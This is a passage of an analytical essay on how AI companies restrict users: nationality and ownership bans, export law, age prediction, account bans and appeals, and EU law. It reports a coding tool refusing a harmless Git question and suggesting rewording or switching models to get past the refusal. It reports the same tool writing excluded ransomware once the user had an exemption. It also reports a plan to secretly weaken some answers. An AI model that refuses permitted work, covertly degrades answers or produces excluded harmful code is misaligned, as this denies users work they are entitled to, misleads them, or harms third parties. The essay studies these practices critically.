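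The Chinese cases are evidence against an automatic passport ban, at least for China. One subscriber's Chinese passport passed the check, but the account was later closed. Another user passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others kept using Claude. An automatic ban would have stopped all of them at the first check. However, Anthropic could be stricter with Russian documents, or it could have changed its practice between the two dates.

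The user in Georgia received a letter accusing him of breaking the usage policy, though Tech Times UK notes that nobody has established that the letter is authentic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers how people use the company's products and lets the company end access if it suspects a violation. The letter gave the wrong reason if Anthropic closed the account because of a passport, but the passport may have been irrelevant if the user had done something else. 袁 describes a user in China who had expected for more than a year to lose his account for being Chinese, but lost it because the system classified him as under 18.

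Complaints also can't show how common such bans are. Suppose 1,000 Russians in supported countries took the check and 50 lost their accounts. Most of the 50 might post about it, but hardly any of the other 950 would, so a reader of Reddit could easily conclude that every Russian fails. Anthropic could show how common the bans are by publishing the failure rate among users in supported locations, broken down by the country that issued their ID.

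### Does the argument from compulsion work?

The best argument for ownership rules is legal compulsion, which doesn't depend on a group's past misconduct. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. If officials demand a company's data or its access to Claude, even a company of good character may have no lawful way to refuse. Unlike the statistics about risky groups in earlier examples, compulsion is a fact about each firm's own position. It would help explain a diversion if one occurred, so it passes Thomson's causal test.

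Two other reasons support a rule without exceptions. Diversion is hard to detect, because a subsidiary that uses Claude for ordinary programming sends much the same requests as one that passes the results to a military laboratory. A company must also obey export law even if it disagrees with it.

The argument is fairly strong for companies. A firm can supply a state with engineers, data and thousands of accounts, and its owners can sell their stake to escape the rule. A ban on a firm also implies little about any employee's morals. But the argument proves less than Anthropic needs, because a government that can legally compel a firm to help won't necessarily do so. A Chinese-owned bakery chain in Madrid that uses Claude to translate its menus has almost nothing a state could divert. Many governments, including the US government, can also secretly compel companies to hand over data, and a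 European business could make a similar case against American suppliers.

The ownership rule also works best on firms that are willing to obey it. A bank's subsidiary with a compliance department will stop using Claude when it reads the terms, while the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation used fraudulent accounts. The rule gives Anthropic a clear ground for closing such accounts, but Anthropic must first detect them from how they are used.

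The case is weaker for people who live in an unsupported country. A student in Kazan is subject to Russian law, but the Russian state gains little from her using a model for chemistry homework, and its operatives can get accounts without her. Banning her is easier to defend as a decision not to do business in Russia than as a judgement about danger. A company may be unable to enforce its terms there or deal with the local authorities, and that would be true for every customer in the country. The ban still harms people who had no part in their government's conduct, including journalists and dissidents who might have used the model to oppose it.

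The argument is hardest to apply to emigrants, because their citizenship is weak evidence of which government can give them orders now. A Russian in Wellington is beyond the reach of the Russian police, and many Russians abroad left because they opposed their government. The Russian state can still pressure emigrants by threatening relatives at home, but it can do the same to anyone with family there, including New Zealand citizens.

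If a passport matters mainly as evidence of residence, the company can ask for better evidence. Suppose 10,000 people with Russian passports reach the identity check. 8,000 of them are secretly using Claude from Russia, and 2,000 are emigrants living in supported countries. Banning them all removes 2,000 eligible customers. Now suppose the company also accepts a visa, a lease or a local bank card, and that 90% of the emigrants can supply one and 5% of the people in Russia can fake one. The company then keeps 1,800 of the emigrants and lets 400 ineligible people through. Most of those 400 are probably harmless too, so this seems better than banning everyone.

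An EU sanctions regulation stops banks from accepting deposits above €100,000 from Russian nationals but exempts those with an EU residence permit. The EU adopted the rule as part of its response to a war, but still let individual evidence of residence override citizenship. An AI company whose published rules don't mention citizenship has less reason to be stricter.

Anthropic's ownership rule raises the same problem for emigrants who start businesses. If a Russian founder has moved to Armenia and owns all of a software firm there, it isn't obvious whether someone "from" an unsupported region controls it. Reading "from" as citizenship would exclude the firm permanently, though Russian law may have no more power over it than over its Armenian competitors. Reading it as residence fits the argument from compulsion much better.

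### What the law allows

American export law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence, and the company may need a licence. Green-card holders and refugees generally don't count as foreign persons under this rule. Anthropic mentioned no such exception in its account of the June order. The order was also unusual because users of a hosted model don't normally receive its code. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

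However, export law doesn't let employers treat foreign staff as they please. US immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless another law requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during its export checks. An AI laboratory that stopped hiring permanent residents to prepare for another order like June's could also break this law.

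Customers have less consistent protection. Federal civil rights law often forbids discrimination by national origin without forbidding it by citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a Texas clothing maker to refuse jobs to all non-citizens, but warned that a citizenship rule could be illegal if it was used to discriminate by national origin. A rule against Russian citizens alone looks more like national-origin discrimination than a rule against all non-citizens. Another federal law gives everyone in the country an equal right to make contracts, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether it stops private businesses from turning away non-citizens.

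California, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are based, goes further. Its Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship, immigration status, national origin or primary language, though it allows immigration checks that federal law requires. A Russian citizen in San Francisco who lost an account only because of their citizenship would seem to have a good claim. But the act protects people within the state's jurisdiction, so it probably wouldn't help the subscriber in Wellington. New Zealand's Human Rights Act does cover citizenship in the supply of services, but he would have to enforce it against an overseas company.

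EU law offers limited protection when access depends on nationality. The treaty's ban on nationality discrimination mainly protects citizens of one EU country from the rules of another, and the directive against racial discrimination does not cover different treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a Danish citizen for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth does not by itself indicate an ethnic origin.

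A 2018 regulation on geo-blocking may be more useful to emigrants. It forbids traders from denying many online services to customers in the EU because of their nationality or place of residence, and it covers consumers who live in the EU but are citizens of another country. A Russian in Berlin could therefore have a stronger case than a Russian in Tbilisi with identical documents and chats. The regulation makes an exception if EU law, or national law that complies with it, prevents the sale, but a company's own policy does not qualify for that exception.

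### What happened when banks dropped whole groups

Banks have faced similar pressures for longer. A bank that serves a money launderer risks an enormous fine, but it may earn very little from a small customer in a risky line of business. Many banks responded by closing the accounts of whole categories of customers, a practice known as de-risking. The US Treasury defines de-risking as indiscriminately ending or restricting relationships with broad categories of customers instead of managing each customer's risk.

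In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, won a temporary injunction. It was a major channel for the estimated $1.3 billion a year that Somalis abroad were then sending to their families. A 2015 World Bank survey found that 28% of the money-transfer companies that responded could no longer get banking services. Families needed the transfers for food and school fees, and banks had no reason to suspect most of these families.

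In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits that worked abroad also reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, affecting 37%, while about 6% had lost accounts. An aid group looks risky to banks if it works in a place like Syria or Somalia, where people need its help because of the conditions there.

This is better evidence about who was hurt than about whether the policy stopped any crime. The surveys relied on organisations that chose to answer, and those with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Some money-transfer firms that lost their accounts stayed in business by carrying cash across borders, which is harder for investigators to trace than a bank transfer. Users who lose access to Claude may likewise turn to open-weight models.

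The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking identified profit as the main reason for the practice, and AI companies have a similar incentive. Suppose checking where an emigrant lives costs $30 of staff time, and the account earns the company $5 a month in profit. The check takes six months to pay for itself, while a ban costs the company almost nothing. The company can then exclude more people than its own rules require without anybody deciding that they are dangerous. It would check a large corporate customer with a complicated ownership structure, because that customer's business is worth the expense.

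Losing a bank account is worse than losing a chatbot because it can stop somebody from receiving wages or renting a flat. For that reason, the EU decided in 2014 that everyone legally resident there, including asylum seekers, should have a right to a basic payment account. A Russian programmer in Tbilisi who loses Claude can switch to an open-weight model that is some months behind. The difference in quality matters more if employers come to expect the best tools, or if the work is defending a hospital's network against attackers who ignore the access rules.

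## What can a wrongly restricted user do?

Every access rule restricts some people by mistake, and the harm depends partly on how easily they can get the mistake corrected. Suppose one company makes all new users prove their profession before it answers dual-use requests. The rule stops 1,000 innocent people, but each gets past it in ten minutes by uploading a certificate, so they lose about 167 hours in total. A second company instead reviews each user's record. It wrongly bans only ten of the same 1,000 people but accepts no appeals. If each of the ten goes without the model for a year, they lose ten years in total. The first company's group rule does far less harm, even though the second company judged people individually and was right about 99% of them.

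That result depends on the exception working for nearly everybody. If 50 of the 1,000 people have no certificate to upload, the first company shuts out five times as many innocent people as the second.

The remedies at OpenAI and Anthropic vary a great deal.

| Restriction | What the user learns | What the user must prove | How long it takes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security question blocked by Claude's coding tool, April 2026 | The type of rule, and where to apply for an exemption | That they do legitimate security work | A few days in one case | Anthropic |
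| Weakened answers about AI development, as first planned for Fable 5 | Nothing | No remedy | No remedy | No remedy |
| Teen version of ChatGPT | That the account has changed, and how to verify | That they are 18 or over | A short time after the check | Persona checks, OpenAI lifts the limits |
| Account ban by Anthropic | That the account is closed | That the ban was a mistake | No stated deadline | Anthropic's Safeguards team |
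| Account closure by OpenAI | Usually a reason, by email | That the closure was a mistake | No stated deadline | OpenAI |

### A form that asks about the user

In April 2026, Helton, who works in security, asked Claude's coding tool about new configuration options for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The tool refused. Its error message mentioned "violative cyber content", cited Anthropic's Usage Policy and linked to the verification programme's form. It also suggested rewording the message, starting a new session or switching to an older model.

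The notice was fairly good, since Helton learned immediately that a safeguard had been triggered, roughly why, and how to keep working in the meantime. But the message also said that an innocent request appeared to break the rules, and Helton couldn't use the form to correct that. The form was about how the applicant used Claude, but the problem was that a classifier had misclassified a question about Git. A web designer with the same question and no security work to describe would have had little to write. A button for reporting the error would have helped both of them and given Anthropic examples of false positives to train on.

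The exemption was also much broader than correcting the mistake required. Helton's approval for dual-use work excluded ransomware, but the tool would then write it anyway. This is one person's experience, from before Anthropic divided the programme into tiers. Still, a company that responds to a false positive by broadly loosening a user's safeguards takes a risk it could avoid by correcting only that decision.

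### Answers that got worse without notice

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to weaken some answers without telling the user. The restriction covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Fable handed cybersecurity requests to another model. For requests about frontier model development, Anthropic would instead alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or retrain a small part of the model, according to the original text, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

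Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted a safeguard that would also stop people who ignored the terms. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds negligible, but if those organisations sent only an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. (The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, which seems likely.)

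The protest began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

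Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the restriction visible. It said that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and that developers using the API would receive a reason. The restriction stayed, so the change addressed Ball's complaint about secrecy better than Howard's about unequal access. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

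Anthropic explained in a statement to developers that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so it produces fewer false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change to a visible safeguard.

A hidden safeguard may wrongly restrict fewer requests than a visible one, but its errors cost innocent users more. Suppose the hidden version wrongly weakens the answers to three requests in every 10,000 and the visible version wrongly redirects nine. A user who trusts a deliberately weakened answer might waste $500 on a failed training run, while one who sees the notice loses perhaps $5 worth of time. For every 10,000 requests, the hidden version would then cost innocent users $1,500 and the visible one $45. Users also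 can't report errors they don't notice, so Anthropic would have struggled to find out whether its hidden safeguard was as precise as the company believed.

Secrecy is easier to defend when it covers only how a safeguard works. A company can tell a user that it has restricted an answer without revealing which words or patterns set off the classifier. An attacker learns far less from such a notice than from a full explanation.

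### Making adults prove their age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to follow in the EU some weeks later. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, which makes sense because users can easily enter a false one.

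ChatGPT applies the teen version if the system predicts that the user may be a minor, or if OpenAI isn't confident either way. This version limits content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges and depictions of self-harm, but the account stays open. If a new prediction moves an adult into this version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. It also says it stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

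The only published error rate is for minors. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI has been refining the system, so the figure may be out of date. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often the system mistakes adults for minors, which would show how many people have to prove their age because of a mistake.

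There is a good argument for requiring adults to prove their age. Most can do so in minutes with a document, while a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has no reason to admit their age. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version also loses only some content until they verify, whereas a teenager in the adult version may see something harmful without anybody noticing the error.

Predicting age also requires fewer people to show documents than checking everyone does. Suppose that 10 million adults and one million minors use a service, and that the system restricts 2% of the adults and 88% of the minors. It then restricts 880,000 minors and 200,000 adults, so at most 200,000 adults need to verify their age, instead of 10 million. About 81% of the restricted users are minors. This share of correct restrictions is far higher than in the earlier examples about misuse, because minors are much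 more common than malicious users.

Some adults still object to being misread by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal data to correct it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. When OpenAI announced the plan, it called it "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The compromise is harder on some adults, such as those who write about their own history of self-harm. They may need the conversations that the teen version limits, and may be the least willing to link their face to the account.

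The argument for making misclassified adults prove their age also assumes that all of them can. In January OpenAI promised that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Its help page now says that verification isn't available to every account, and that a fault in the mobile apps shows the option to some people who can't use it. The page says that adults moved to the teen version by an updated age prediction can still verify at any time, but it doesn't assure this for adults whose accounts were in the teen version from the beginning.

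### Appealing a ban

A banned user usually has more to disprove than an adult wrongly placed in the teen version, and may not know what the accusation is. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to appeal by logging in and filling out a form. They can also delete their account and usually export their data, though some violations may limit the export. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation, members in good standing can ask for a review. According to the page, which sets no deadline for any of this, replies currently take longer than normal.

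OpenAI says its notices contain the reason for a closure and a link for appeals, and it asks users to explain why they think it made a mistake. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons. If a classifier flags a penetration tester's work, the tester can show a contract for the job only if they know which job was flagged.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has also used identity checks as a way to appeal. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the new policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) notes that users may get several attempts, and that Anthropic's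 help pages also mention routine integrity checks, so the identity checks are not only for appeals.

Showing ID is a good way to resolve a flag about age or a suspicion that one person is running dozens of accounts, but it does little to resolve a flag about conduct because it doesn't show intent. It may also create a new problem, as it apparently did for the users who lost accounts after showing Russian documents. Techzine (2026) reports that the policy exempts business customers and leaves it unclear what happens to consumers who refuse to show ID.

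Anthropic publishes how many bans it reverses. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest figures, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gives those for 2024. No AI Lockout, a campaign site, reports the appeal figures for the second half of 2025 in *Public Data. Public Sources*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
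| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The success rate roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The identity checks can't explain the rise, because they began after the period ended.

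These figures don't show how many bans were wrong. The number is probably above 42,000, because many innocent people never appeal and some who do will lose. It is probably far below 1.2 million, which is about 11% of all 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in six months, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, while a fraudster with 20,000 accounts will just replace the banned ones. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having experienced staff review a few thousand bans chosen at random.

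OpenAI doesn't seem to publish comparable worldwide totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports, and links to separate reports for the EU. In the EU data, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total doesn't show how many people lost access. The European Commission says that social media and other online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed to them. Most of those decisions presumably concerned posts rather than whole accounts, so the reversal rate is a poor benchmark for AI companies.

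Individual appeals can also fail when a single fault affects many accounts. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of accounts. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, and that OpenAI restored access and emailed the people affected. Yet the following week, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company was denying appeals without explanation. The reply confirmed the fault and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. Some of the people complaining may have lost their accounts for other reasons. But a company that knows a fault has closed many accounts should find and restore all of them itself, without making each owner appeal.

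### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to AI services offered to people in the EU, whatever the user's nationality and wherever the company is based. It covers chatbots, developer interfaces and age prediction if they process personal data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the result.

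Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A single refusal is very unlikely to count as significant, but a ban might, at least for a freelancer who depends on the model for a living. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied the article to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, and held that the decisions were still automated because the human check was largely symbolic.

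Anthropic's 11.4 million bans came to about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day, so software probably made most of the decisions. Appeals came to only about 2,200 a day, and some 70 reviewers working the same hours could have spent 15 minutes on each. A company with too many bans to review individually can therefore still have a person review every appeal.

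EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised a proposal to weaken this right so that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between the member states had dropped the change.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives more specific rights but covers fewer AI services. A hosting service that suspends an account because of what the user posted or stored must explain the facts, the rule it applied and whether it used automation. An online platform, which is a hosting service that also spreads its users' content to the public, must let users complain for free for at least six months and can't leave decisions on those complaints to software alone. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

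A gallery of videos or custom chatbots fits the definition of a platform much better than a private chat. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law. Neither document covers the interfaces through which other businesses use the models. Someone who loses an account over a public chatbot they built therefore has a clearer right to an explanation than someone who loses one over a private question about an exploit.

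The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but this alone gives banned users no new appeal, because the right to complain under the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, not search engines. The category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for ChatGPT's search function at 185.6 million. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

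ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may help outsiders study bans. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that approved researchers will be able to request data about systemic risks. These researchers could perhaps ask whether wrongful bans affect some groups more than others. OpenAI might object that the designation concerns search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled how far the duties apply to the chat function.

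Experience with social media suggests that outside review will be difficult even where the law provides it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs to review the decision. With a chatbot, that content would be the user's private conversations. An innocent user might gladly let a reviewer read them, but the company would still have to hand them over and identify the ones that led to the ban.
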